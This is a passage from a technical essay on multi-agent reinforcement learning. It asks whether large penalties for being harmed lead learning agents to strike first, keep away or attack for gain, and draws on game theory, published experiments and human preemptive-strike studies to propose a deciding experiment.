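The stag hunt and sumo results are consistent with each other if risk aversion favours the action with the mildest bad outcomes, whatever that action is. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) proved a version of this for large populations in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. In their model, agents meet at random, and one agent at a time reconsiders its action. It usually picks whichever action looks better against the current population, but occasionally makes a mistake. The theorems describe which states the population occupies nearly all the time in the long run when mistakes are very rare.

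The agents judge a random payoff X by its entropic risk measure, another way to weight good and bad outcomes unequally:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right]$$

Here a negative β means risk aversion, the reverse of the theory in *The Price of Paranoia*. For β near 0, the measure is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. Their formula for the point at which an agent switches actions, written as a strike threshold, is

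$$q^*_\beta=\frac{e^{\beta R}-e^{\beta T}}{(e^{\beta R}-e^{\beta T})+(e^{\beta P}-e^{\beta S})}$$

This is the ordinary strike threshold with each payoff x replaced by $e^{\beta x}$. If mistakes are equally likely whatever they cost, the population ends up holding back when the threshold is above 0.5 and attacking when it is below. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the theorems with two games, which can be read as choices between holding back and attacking:

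| R | T | P | S | Threshold at β = −1 | At β = 0 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

In the first game, mutual restraint yields more (R = 4) than mutual attack (P = 3). But an agent that holds back can end up with 0, while one that attacks gets at least 2. Risk-averse and risk-neutral populations therefore end up attacking. A population holds back only if it is risk-seeking enough, with β above about 0.28.

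The second game also rewards mutual restraint, but the worst outcome of attacking is worse than the worst outcome of holding back. An agent that attacks a peaceful partner gets 0, while an agent that is attacked still gets 1. The population therefore ends up holding back whatever its attitude to risk. The same would happen among the food gatherers only if attacking a harmless co-player reduced the attacker's reward at least as much as being attacked reduces the victim's.

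These theorems assume that agents know the payoffs and what share of the population attacks, which independent learners have to discover. They also don't cover how long the population takes to settle. But they explain why a risk-averse objective has no fixed effect on aggression.

Even the possibility of a failed attack can reverse the effect. Consider a food gatherer facing one hostile approach in ten and a harm penalty of 6. If it strikes a hostile co-player, it still suffers the full penalty 30% of the time (σ = 0.3). If it keeps away, it gives up half a point of food and suffers the full penalty 40% of the time (ρ = 0.4). The value of each action depends on which outcomes the agent counts:

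| Outcomes counted | Hold back | Keep away | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Worst half | −0.40 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| Worst tenth | −6.00 | −1.90 | −1.80 |
| Worst hundredth | −6.00 | −5.50 | −6.00 |

The risk-neutral agent holds back, and an agent that counts only the worst half of its outcomes keeps away. If it counts only the worst tenth, striking becomes slightly better because it prevents a little more harm. If it counts only the worst hundredth, the agent keeps away again. It then counts only cases where its protection failed, and a failed strike is as bad as not having struck. Keeping away scores half a point higher in these cases because the agent found food elsewhere.

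Strong risk aversion can therefore lead to a first strike when striking is the most reliable protection, but an agent that considers only the worst case gets no benefit from a strike that sometimes fails completely. The stag hunts do not test this, because foraging alone never fails. The sumo bouts include attacks that can fail, but no harmless opponents and no safe way to leave. Testing this would require training agents at several levels of risk aversion in a game with all three options, while varying how often a strike fails.

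## How agents learn from rare attacks and ambiguous co-players

An agent with no aversion to risk can still learn to treat a peaceful co-player as a threat. Its estimates come from training, when even peaceful agents sometimes fire at random. An independent learner cannot tell an accidental hit from a deliberate one.

### Accidental shots

At the end of training in Gathering, even an agent that has learned never to attack still fires a random shot about once every 80 actions. If every shot hit and cost the target 50 points, the target would lose an average of about 0.6 points per step. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent that picked one every other step would lose more to random shots than it earned.

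In practice most random shots miss. Over a ten-step encounter, a peaceful co-player has a 12% chance of firing at least once, but only about a 1.2% chance of hitting the agent if one shot in ten is on target. With a penalty of 50 and a strike that always works, the strike threshold is a 2% chance of being hit. The agent therefore does better to leave this co-player alone, though it would do better to shoot if the co-player's random shots always hit.

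During training, a co-player's random actions can include shooting the agent, so it makes sense for the agent to shoot first. When the designers later switch off random actions, the co-player stops misfiring, but the agent keeps the policy it learned in training, so shooting first becomes a mistake.

Q-learning doesn't correct for a co-player's random shots, because its update treats the resulting rewards like any others. It does keep the agent's own later random actions from lowering its estimates, because the update uses the value of the best next action.

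The problem grows with the number of agents. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them is exploring at a given step is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If ten agents each independently explore 10% of the time, the chance that at least one takes a random action on a given step is 65%. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call the resulting difficulty the "alter-exploration problem". One agent's random action changes what the others learn, and if they adapt too quickly, their new behaviour disturbs the first agent's learning.

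An agent can also become aggressive after an accidental attack earns it a reward. Tang and colleagues trained two Agar.io agents that at first sometimes hunted close together. Then one happened to eat part of the other, which earned it a large bonus, and its policy became aggressive. The other presumably learned that being close was dangerous, and the two ended up hunting apart.

### A few large losses in a batch

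Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from batches of experience. Many implementations first normalise each batch by subtracting the average from every sample and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the samples vary. This keeps updates at a steady size, but a few very large losses can almost entirely determine the standard deviation.

Suppose that 1% of samples are attacks and that the rest are ordinary steps, half worth 1 point and half worth nothing. After normalising, the signals have these sizes, in standard deviations:

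| Harm penalty | A one-point difference in food | An attack, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 2.0 | – |
| 5 | 1.35 | −7.4 |
| 50 | 0.20 | −9.9 |
| 500 | 0.02 | −9.9 |

Raising the penalty from 50 to 500 barely changes the signal from an attack but makes the signal from food ten times weaker. The food signal matters for restraint because a food gatherer that shoots a harmless co-player loses only the food it would have eaten.

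Normalising divides every sample by the same number, so it does not change which action is better on average. But attacks mean the agent needs more experience to find out which action that is. If attacks are equally likely after either of two actions, the agent needs about 200 samples of each to distinguish a one-point difference from chance, compared with about 2 if there are no attacks.

Small batches can also miss attacks entirely. A batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing none. The agent then learns about food at full strength, until a batch with one or two attacks pushes it hard away from whatever it was doing when attacked. Learning is steadier with batches of several thousand samples.

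Tang and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by the same number does not change the best strategy but can greatly affect training stability. They multiplied rewards by 0.1 in their grid games. This shrinks every reward and penalty by the same factor, so it would not help an agent notice a food reward that is much smaller than a penalty.

### No feedback after a strike

An agent that shoots an approaching co-player or runs away never finds out whether the co-player would have attacked. If the agent underestimates the value of waiting, it therefore stops collecting the experience that would correct its estimate.

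Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They showed that learners that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

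To estimate how large the effect might be, suppose that 1% of approaches to a food gatherer are hostile, the penalty is 50 points, and a strike always works. Holding back earns 0.49 points on average and striking earns nothing, so the agent should hold back. The agent uses a learning rate of 0.1 and chooses between the two actions at random in 10% of encounters.

After a long peaceful run, the agent's estimate of the value of holding back is close to 1. A single hit lowers it to about −4.1, and the agent must then hold back in 16 peaceful encounters before the estimate rises above zero again. Because the agent now prefers to strike and holds back only 5% of the time, this takes about 320 encounters. The next hit comes about 100 encounters after it recovers, so the agent spends roughly three quarters of its time striking, even though holding back is the better action.

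The agent would take about 3,200 encounters to recover if it chose randomly in only 1% of encounters, and it would never recover if it stopped exploring after a hit.

If the agent instead overestimates the value of holding back, it keeps holding back, soon gets hit, and lowers its estimate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that, like an exploring agent, choose a poor-looking option less often but don't give it up entirely. Denrell has also used the effect to explain in-group bias and discrimination among people.

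Denrell and March found that learning more slowly reduces the bias. At a learning rate of 0.01, a hit typically lowers the gatherer's estimate from 0.49 to just below zero, and two peaceful encounters restore it. But Denrell and March also note that slow learners stay longer with options that really are bad. This gatherer would take about ten times as long to learn that its co-player had turned hostile.

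Missing feedback can also preserve restraint, because an agent that stopped striking while its aim was poor may not discover that its aim has improved. The effect favours whichever action looked better early on, but agents are especially likely to abandon restraint because one bad encounter can bring such a large penalty.

A neural network may weaken the effect because it uses the same weights to estimate the value of many situations. Peaceful encounters at a distance can raise its estimates for close ones, but one hit can also lower its estimates for every kind of approach.

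### Partners' mistakes in a game without attacks

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied how random partners affect learning in a simpler setting. In their "penalty game", two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the same reward:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
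| Agent plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents do best if both play A or both play C. If one plays A and the other plays C, both receive the penalty k, which is zero or negative. Action B earns little but never leads to a penalty.

Early in training, the partner chooses roughly at random. Playing A or C then earns an average of (10 + k)/3, while playing B earns 2/3, so the good actions look worse than B once the penalty exceeds 8. With k at −100, they average −30. Both agents switch to B, and neither has a reason to change once it sees the other playing B.

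Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made the best outcomes less likely, and they considered failure virtually certain at −100. Matignon and colleagues later showed that the result depends heavily on how exploration ends. They trained independent Q-learners on the same game with the same penalty, and changed only how fast the agents moved from random choices to their best estimates:

| Share of randomness setting kept each round | Runs that found a best outcome |
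|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

The fastest schedule had almost ended exploration within 100 of the 3,000 rounds, while the partner's early mistakes still dominated the estimates. The slowest left the agents still exploring a good deal at the end. A large penalty therefore leaves less margin for error in choosing a schedule, though it doesn't make failure inevitable. Designers usually find a good schedule by trial and error.

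Noise from other sources makes this harder. Matignon and colleagues also built a version for more agents in which some rewards were partly random. With these rewards, independent Q-learners found a best outcome in every run with two agents, but in only 6% of runs with four. Without the randomness, they found one in every run with either two or four agents. When rewards are noisy, an agent that receives a poor one cannot tell whether its partners made a mistake or it was unlucky.

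In another of their tests, one agent first chose between a safe route worth 7 points and a route where both agents had to pick matching actions. Each agent explored 5% of the time throughout. With no penalty for a mismatch, independent Q-learners always learned to take the second route and match. With a penalty of 100, they did so in only 6% of runs and otherwise took the safe route. The matching route was still learnable, since agents using either of two learning rules that gave less weight to bad surprises learned it in every run.

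Taking the safe route is more like keeping away than striking first. The agents share their rewards in all these games, so none of the results shows that a partner's mistakes lead to attacks.

### When exploration ends cooperation

Partners' mistakes might also undo cooperation that agents have learned. Ganguly and colleagues argue that a learner reacts to its partner's random defections as if the partner had become hostile. It cooperates less, which gives the partner reason to cooperate less too, and both end up with the safe outcome.

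How much a co-player must explore before striking it becomes the better choice depends on the payoffs. Suppose the co-player always intends to hold back, but a fraction δ of the time it explores, holding back or attacking with equal probability. It then attacks with probability δ/2, so the agent does better to strike when δ is more than twice the strike threshold. If a strike always works, this happens when δ is above 20% for a penalty of 9, and above 2% for a penalty of 99. A larger penalty therefore makes agents strike at lower levels of exploration, as well as at lower levels of hostility.

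Cooperation can withstand far more random play in the stag hunt that Ganguly and colleagues use. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the partner does so at least 70% of the time, so it remains worthwhile even if a partner that otherwise always hunts stag acts at random in up to 60% of rounds. Exploration on that scale is common early in training, but less so after agents have learned to cooperate. Cooperation is much more fragile in pairs that hunt stag only slightly more than 70% of the time.

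Their proof of collapse has a gap. For an agent that starts a small distance ε above the critical probability p*, the formula for its cooperation over time is

$$p(t)\approx p^*+\epsilon e^{-\lambda\delta t}$$

Here δ is the partner's exploration rate and λ depends on the learning rate and the payoffs. This expression falls towards p* but never drops below it, so only a run of unlucky rounds could push the agent below p*. Contrary to their claim that the collapse is irreversible, the agent can also recover if its partner keeps cooperating, because its incentive to cooperate depends on how often the partner does.

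The experiments show a milder effect than the theory predicts. Against an opponent that picked a new random strategy at every step, ordinary PPO still hunted stag about 63% of the time. If the opponent favoured neither action, it would have hunted stag only half the time, making hare the better choice. In a separate comparison with 40% partner noise, risk-neutral agents still cooperated more than 90% of the time. The argument is therefore more convincing for games with large penalties, which these experiments did not include.

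### Reading an ambiguous approach

So far the agent has known nothing about a co-player except how often approaches end badly. Usually it can also see something that hints at intent. Suppose that 5% of co-players are hostile, and that 80% of hostile co-players approach fast, compared with 20% of peaceful ones. In 1,000 encounters, the agent would see the following:

| What the agent sees | Hostile | Peaceful | Chance of hostility | Penalty above which striking is better |
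|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | 40 | 190 | 17% | 4.75 |
| Slow approach | 10 | 760 | 1.3% | 76 |
| Speed not visible | 50 | 950 | 5% | 19 |

The last column assumes the food gatherers' payoffs and a strike that always works (σ = 0). If the penalty is above 4.75, the agent does better by shooting every co-player that approaches fast, although 83% of them are peaceful. Most are peaceful because there are nineteen times as many peaceful co-players as hostile ones, and a fast approach is only four times as common among the hostile ones.

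An imperfect signal such as approach speed can cause first strikes at a moderate penalty and prevent them at a large one. With a penalty of 10, an agent that can't see speed does better to hold back from everyone, while one that can see it shoots the 230 in every 1,000 co-players that approach fast. With a penalty of 50, an agent that can't see speed shoots everyone, while one that can see it spares the 770 that approach slowly.

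A better signal makes the strikes more accurate. If 95% of hostile co-players approached fast and only 5% of peaceful ones did, half of the fast co-players would be hostile. The agent would then shoot the fast ones, 95 in every 1,000 co-players, and would spare the slow ones unless the penalty was above 361.

Accidental shots mostly change how the agent treats co-players that look harmless. If peaceful co-players hit the agent by accident in 2% of encounters, the penalty needed to justify shooting a fast co-player falls only from 4.75 to about 4.3, but the penalty needed for a slow one falls from 76 to about 30.

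An independent learner that observes speed can learn the same choices, but its co-players may be learning too. Peaceful co-players that get shot for approaching fast may learn to slow down, which makes a fast approach a better sign of hostility. Hostile co-players have the same reason to slow down, and if they do, speed becomes a weaker sign.

### Waiting for a sign of attack

*The Hero's Dilemma*, by Maina-Kilaas, Montañez and colleagues, compares agents that can read an opponent's intentions with agents that cannot. A "hero" hides from an "adversary" for ten steps. In the standard version, the adversary has a 10% chance of finding the hero at each step, so about 35% of the time it never does. Once it finds the hero, it prepares an attack that has a 70% chance of killing the hero. The hero's attack has a 50% chance of killing the adversary, or 70% if the adversary hasn't found the hero yet.

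The researchers wrote several strategies for the hero and ran 50,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The hero always attacked immediately under one strategy, never attacked under another, and under others attacked at random or only after the adversary had. The hero that could read intentions waited until the adversary had found it and was preparing to attack, then attacked first.

Heroes that read intentions had the best chance of survival in most settings. When surprise brought no advantage, about 80% of them survived, compared with about 60% of heroes using the other strategies. Attacking at once was better when the hero was very strong, when surprise helped a lot, when the adversary was likely to find the hero anyway, or when the adversary attacked so soon after finding the hero that the hero had no time to react.

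To check whether caution alone explained the benefit, the researchers added a hero that attacked about as often as the one that read intentions, but at random times. The random attacker survived less often, so the benefit came from the timing of the attacks.

The hero that reads intentions still strikes first, but it can reserve these strikes for adversaries that are about to attack, and more adversaries survive than when the hero always attacks at once. The score records only the hero's survival, which is like a harm penalty so large that no amount of food could matter. The results therefore also show that avoiding harm need not favour immediate attack, even when nothing else counts.

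However, the simulations involve no learning, so they cannot show whether training would lead agents to any of these strategies. The hero also always identifies intentions correctly, and an adversary that finds it always attacks. An agent facing an ambiguous approach cannot be sure what the other agent intends or whether it will attack.

### Training with varied partners

Tang and colleagues trained agents to tell partners apart. In each training episode, the agent met a partner drawn at random from a set of partners with different habits. The agent's policy received no label for the partner, so the agent had to infer the partner's type from what it observed. A memory component in the network let the agent use information from earlier steps. The part of the network that estimated future reward did receive the label during training, which made learning more stable.

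In the repeated stag hunt, where a player that cooperated alone lost 50 points, the resulting agent adjusted to partners it had never encountered. It cooperated in about 7 of 10 rounds with a partner that cooperated first and then copied the agent's last move, and in about 5 of 10 with one that acted at random.

They ran a similar test in Monster-Hunt, a grid game where two agents gain 5 points each for catching a monster together, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. The adaptive agent made about 21 joint catches per episode with an unfamiliar partner that tried to hunt jointly. With one that only ate apples, it made about 3 and mostly ate apples too. It rarely met the monster alone. The number of joint catches varied greatly between runs with two other kinds of partner.

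The hardest test was in Agar.io, where the researchers replaced the opponent halfway through each episode. They compared the adaptive agent's reward in the second half with that of agents specialised for one kind of opponent:

| Opponent in the second half | Adaptive agent | Specialist in cooperating | Specialist in competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cooperative | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

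The adaptive agent did almost as well as the right specialist against a competitive opponent, and better than the wrong specialist with either kind of partner. But it still attacked partners it recognised as cooperative. Late in training, its attacks rose against both kinds of partner, which Tang and colleagues interpret as learning to exploit them. Eating a partner earns reward in Agar.io, so the agent could have attacked for that reward alone, without any fear. The researchers kept the harm penalty fixed in each of these tests and did not record who attacked first, so the results don't show whether agents that are better at telling partners apart make fewer preemptive strikes.

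They note that the method cannot work in a game with only one round, because the agent has no earlier behaviour to learn from. A first strike that disables a co-player creates much the same problem in a longer game, because the agent never sees what the co-player would have done. In the repeated stag hunt, by contrast, an agent can play safe in the first round, see whether its partner cooperates, and lose only 1 point if it does.

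## Experiments that separate fear of harm from the gain of attacking

A direct test of harm penalties would raise the victim's loss while keeping the attacker's gain fixed. It would also count first strikes on peaceful partners, because all three answers allow for shooting a partner that is about to attack. Lengthening the removal time in Gathering changes both the victim's loss and the attacker's gain. Other experiments come closer to a direct test, but each lacks part of it.

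### Agar.io with and without a penalty for lost mass

The nearest case is the simplified Agar.io that Tang and colleagues used. Two learning agents share a dish with five scripted opponents that run away from them. In both versions of the game, an agent earns x points for eating mass x, whether the mass comes from a scripted opponent or from the other learning agent. An agent that loses mass x also loses x points in the "standard" version, but loses no points in the "aggressive" version.

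Tang and colleagues trained agents in three ways: with ordinary PPO, with PPO plus a bonus for unfamiliar observations, and with "population-based training", which here meant doing several ordinary runs in parallel and keeping the best. An attack means eating a cell that belongs to the other learning agent. A cooperative hunt means catching a scripted cell while the other agent is close by. The averages per episode were:

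| Training | Attacks with penalty | Attacks without | Cooperative hunts with penalty | Cooperative hunts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| PPO with exploration bonus | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.35 | 0.04 |
| Best of several runs | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.94 | 0.01 |

With the penalty, agents attacked each other between 25% and 37% less often and hunted together far more. The figure of 1.94 cooperative hunts is partly due to selection, because population-based training keeps the run with the highest reward. A single ordinary run averaged only 0.48, with a standard deviation almost as large. Each figure comes from only three repeats, but attack rates fell under all three methods.

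The rules of the game make this result weak evidence against the strike-first answer. A cell can eat another only if it is at least 1.2 times as large. If one agent has a cell of size 130 and the other has one of size 100, the larger agent can eat the smaller without being at risk itself. The smaller agent cannot strike, so its residual harm σ is 1. If the sizes are 110 and 100, neither can eat the other. A larger penalty therefore can't lead the vulnerable agent to attack first.

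There are exceptions. An agent can split a large cell in two, and two agents with several cells each may threaten each other. If one agent has cells of 100 and 40 and another has cells of 80 and 50, the first could eat the second's 80 but could also lose its own 40 to that cell. A larger agent might also eat a smaller one before the smaller one can grow. The attack counts include both these cases and ordinary opportunistic attacks.

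The keep-away answer fits these results less well. Agents hunted close together more often with the penalty than without it, even though the penalty gives vulnerable agents more reason to leave. They can usually do so because smaller cells move faster.

One possible explanation is that agents bump into each other early in training, before they have learned to judge size. Suppose each is equally likely to be eaten. With the penalty, an agent gains x in half of these collisions and loses x in the other half, for an average reward of zero. Without the penalty, the average is x/2, so agents are rewarded for colliding and may learn to prey on each other before they discover that hunting together is rewarding. Tang and colleagues did not test this. Their two agents also shared one neural network, so every update combined the experience of attacker and victim. Two independent learners might behave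 differently.

Being harmed still reduces an agent's reward in the version without a penalty, because an agent that loses all its mass drops out and earns nothing more. The experiment therefore compares a smaller L with a larger one. Not every attack in that version reflects conflict. Tang and colleagues found their highest-scoring pair by first training agents with altered rewards. That pair made the most attacks, 0.90 per episode, and about two cooperative hunts, because the agents took turns letting each other eat part of them.

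### The fining beam

The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest appears at first to separate fear from gain much better. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the target loses 50 points when hit, and the shooter loses 1 point for a hit and nothing for a miss. The shooter receives nothing from the target, so greed seems to play no part.

However, the target stays in play and can fire back immediately. Ignoring apples, R is 0, T is −1, S is −50 and P is −51. Fear (P − S) is therefore −1, and an agent does better not to fire, whether or not the other agent does. Raising the fine to 500 would not change this. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents that punish others have reason to avoid hitting one another because they risk retaliation. If so, a larger fine would discourage first strikes.

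Letting a hit disable its target can reverse the incentive to strike, even if the fine stays at 50 points. In the version of Cleanup that Gallego used, a hit also removes the target for 25 steps. If that prevents the target's attack entirely, P rises to −1 and the strike threshold is 2%.

Trained agents do use the original beam, but the clearest reports are about agents with modified rewards. Hughes and colleagues trained some agents with a reward that fell whenever another agent's recent reward exceeded their own. In a group of five, with the setting that worked best, such an agent lost 1.25 points per step for every point by which another was ahead. Fining an agent that was ahead reduced this loss. In Harvest, a single agent of this kind could keep the apples from running out by fining agents that took too many. When all five agents were of this kind, however, the group lost "huge amounts"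 of reward to fines.

Many of these shots must have hit agents that had not fired at anyone, so they were first strikes. But they were not preemptive, because the shooter gained by narrowing the gap in rewards. Hughes and colleagues measured apples, rewards and sustainability but didn't count shots, so their results don't show how often ordinary selfish agents fired.

A later paper, *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024), notes that selfish agents can use the beam to stop others from harvesting apples, so they too can gain from attacking. The beam fines its target but does not move it, so the attacker gains only if the target learns to stay away.

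*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the number of zaps fired in a version of Cleanup where a zap sends its target to a random starting position. Under every algorithm tested, agents tended to zap less as training went on, and the total settled at between 50 and 100 zaps per episode, compared with about 200 cleaning actions. The number should have risen if agents had been learning to fear one another. However, the count doesn't isolate fear of harm, because being moved across the map is a mild harm and agents also gain by moving rivals away from the apples. The total also includes misses, retaliation and random shots.

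*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) comes closer to counting attacks on peaceful partners, because it distinguishes "just" punishment of defectors from unjust punishment. When agents punished those who had wronged them, they punished a lot at first but often chose the wrong targets. They punished more as they learned to target defectors, which earned them reward, and then less as cooperation spread and left fewer defectors.

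When bystanders did the punishing, unjust punishment of cooperators never disappeared. The paper suggests that cooperation had spread so quickly that many agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. If so, these attacks persisted because agents failed to learn, and fear is not needed to explain them.

Avoidance is also easy to miss in these games. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, and say that Hughes and colleagues did the same. This was reasonable because a group with one fewer harvester depletes the apples more slowly and earns a misleadingly high total. But an agent that had learned from 50-point fines to stay away from everyone might also collect no apples, so leaving out these runs could hide the avoidance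 that the keep-away answer predicts.

### People with a button

In the preemptive strike game, whoever presses first disables the other person's button, a rule the original fining beam lacks. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) compared a condition where both people could press with one where only one person could. Nearly all the pressing disappeared when only one person could press.

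Pressing cost the same whether or not the partner could press, so the attacker's gain was fixed, and a partner who couldn't press was certain not to attack. The comparison therefore isolates fear well, but it removes the threat completely. A test of harm penalties would keep the threat and change its size.

Experimenters have used different losses, but in separate experiments. If both people press and are equally fast, each has an even chance of being first. For a pressing cost c and a loss L, the strike threshold is then

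$$q^*=\frac{2c}{c+L}$$

The cost was 100 yen in every experiment in this table. The 2016 figures come from the one-on-one condition in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016).

| Experiment | Starting sum (yen) | Loss if attacked (yen) | Strike threshold | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 1,500 | 1,000 | 18% | 50% |
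| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 1,500 | 1,000 | 18% | 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2016 | 500 | 400 | 40% | about 40% |

Pressing was the better choice in both 2013 studies, but in the 2017 study so few people pressed that those who held back earned more on average. We would expect this in a stag hunt, because a smaller loss makes restraint easier to sustain.

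The rest of the table is less consistent. Participants who faced the smallest loss pressed at the second-highest rate, perhaps because that loss, 400 yen, was 80% of what they had. The two 2013 studies used the same loss, but their rates of pressing differed by 20 percentage points, more than the difference between the second 2013 study and the 2017 study.

The change between those last two studies also differed between men and women. Men pressed about as often when the loss was 500 yen (30%) as when it was 1,000 (32%), while the rate among women fell from 29% to 5%. Mifune and colleagues had not expected this and offer tentative explanations, such as men being overconfident about their speed.

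Questionnaires from the 2017 study support fear as the motive. On a seven-point scale, people who pressed rated their concern that the other person would press first at 5.5 on average, against 3.7 for those who didn't. Only 5 of the 34 who pressed said they would be more satisfied with a successful attack than with peace. However, they answered after the game, when those who had pressed had a reason to justify it.

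The 2016 experiment also had groups of three discuss the decision for five minutes and then face either one person or another group. Groups facing one person attacked about twice as often as individuals facing each other. The researchers suggest that groups felt more threatened because a defeat cost them 1,200 yen in total, three times what it cost a single opponent. But groups facing other groups also stood to lose 1,200 yen, and they attacked about as often as individuals did, so the size of the loss alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers also suggest that groups expected a lone opponent to be frightened and to strike.

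In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) built a longer game that could be used to test the effect of a growing loss. Two players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other, which wipes out the other's earnings, sharply reduces what that player can earn later, and prevents retaliation. By comparing four versions of the game, they found that players did not attack out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would. Each peaceful round raises what a victim would lose, but it also gives the players more reason to trust each other and leaves fewer rounds of future earnings to protect. To learn the effect of the loss from the timing of attacks, an experimenter would therefore also have to vary how quickly earnings grow.

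Fear does not always lead people to attack. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports a group version of the button game in which people facing a potential threat felt intense fear and hope but did not change their behavior.

People's choices may not predict what learning agents would do, because people play once and already have expectations about strangers. Every threshold in the table is below 50%, so two independent policy-gradient learners that began by pressing half the time would end up always pressing in all four experiments, including the one in which 81% of people didn't press. Against a partner whose button doesn't work, the same learners would stop pressing, because each press would cost them 100 yen and bring no benefit.

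### A deciding experiment

The food-gathering experiment could provide the missing test with a few changes. Each agent should be able to eat only food of its own colour, so that disabling another agent frees no extra food. The first co-players should be scripted, with one in ten hostile. Hostile and peaceful co-players should approach in exactly the same way until the hostile ones attack. The experimenter can then vary five things independently.

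The experiments can vary two parameters separately. The harm penalty L lowers only the victim's reward, while a bonus for hitting a co-player changes the attacker's gain without changing the victim's loss. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) shows that this separation is easy to program. In its environment, a player hit by a beam loses 35 points. The shooter loses 20 if the target is unmarked but gains a net 15 if the target carries a mark for breaking a rule. A test of harm penalties needs to keep the shooter's reward fixed and vary the target's loss instead.

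The experimenter can set σ by making some hits fail to disable their target, and can open or close an exit that lets an agent escape. The experimenter can also choose whether co-players are armed.

Suppose that an open exit costs an agent half a point of food and leaves 10% of the harm (ρ = 0.1). An agent that fires misses its 1-point piece of food but collects any bonus. With one armed co-player in ten hostile, the action with the highest average reward is:

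| Harm a strike prevents | Exit | Bonus for a hit | Best action at L = 1 | Best action at L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | closed | 0 | hold back | strike |
| 80% | open | 0 | hold back | keep away |
| 10% | closed | 0 | hold back | hold back |
| 10% | open | 0 | hold back | keep away |
| 80% | open or closed | 2 | strike | strike |
| 10% | closed | 2 | strike | strike |
| 10% | open | 2 | strike | keep away |

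If the co-players are unarmed, the agent does best to strike when there is a bonus for attacking and to hold back when there isn't, whatever the penalty for being harmed.

A larger penalty alone turns restraint into a first strike only in the first row. An experiment that tested only one combination could therefore support any of the three answers. Intermediate penalties would also be worth testing, because the best action can change more than once as L grows.

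The table describes agents that have learned the true averages, and the experiment would show whether real learners do learn them. An agent that has come to shoot everyone gets no evidence that its co-players are now unarmed, so the experimenter should make it hold back in a small share of encounters during training. Otherwise, strikes that began as protection could continue after the danger had gone, and would look like strikes for gain.

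The experiment also needs many runs at each penalty. If 20% of runs ended in first strikes at a low penalty and 50% did at a high one, the experimenter would need about 40 runs at each penalty for a good chance of detecting the difference.

A second stage would replace the scripted co-players with other learners. Scripted co-players keep the chance of hostility fixed, which makes the effect of L easy to measure, but they cannot show whether two agents that start out peaceful would each learn to attack because the other might.

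After training, the experimenter should turn off learning and random actions, then pair the agent with peaceful partners from separate runs in which nobody had a weapon. Some partners should approach as the hostile co-players did, and others in ways the agent has never seen. Shooting the first group could be a reasonable response to a dangerous training environment, but shooting the second would mean that the agent had learned to attack strangers more generally.

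The main measure would be first strikes per close encounter with a peaceful partner. Total shots would be misleading because an agent that avoids everyone rarely fires, and one that fights constantly fires mostly in retaliation. The experimenter should also record who fired first, how often agents left an encounter, and how much food they gave up.

### What each answer predicts

The three answers make different predictions about these changes:

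| Change | Agents strike first | Agents keep away | Gain drives aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise L with no bonus and the exit closed | First strikes rise if strikes work | Agents try to dodge, and strikes stay rare | Strikes stay rare |
| Raise L with no bonus and the exit open | First strikes rise if strikes work | Agents leave more often | Strikes stay rare |
| Disarm co-players, with no bonus | First strikes fade | Agents stop leaving | Strikes stay rare |
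| Add a bonus while L is small | Little change | Little change | First strikes rise |
| Disarm co-players but keep the bonus | First strikes fade | Agents stop leaving | First strikes continue |

These are strong versions of the answers, and the arithmetic above agrees with each in some conditions. It would be strong evidence against the strike-first answer if agents kept holding back at L = 50 with a reliable weapon, no exit and plenty of exploration. First strikes that appeared without any bonus, then declined once co-players had no weapons, would be evidence against the gain answer.

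Whether a large penalty for being harmed teaches agents to keep away depends most on whether they can leave. If agents shot peaceful partners even when leaving protected them better and meant giving up less reward, distance would not be the safeguard that many combat games suggest. If they left when they could and shot only when they couldn't, the same penalty would produce both behaviours, depending on the map's layout.

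### The same test with language models

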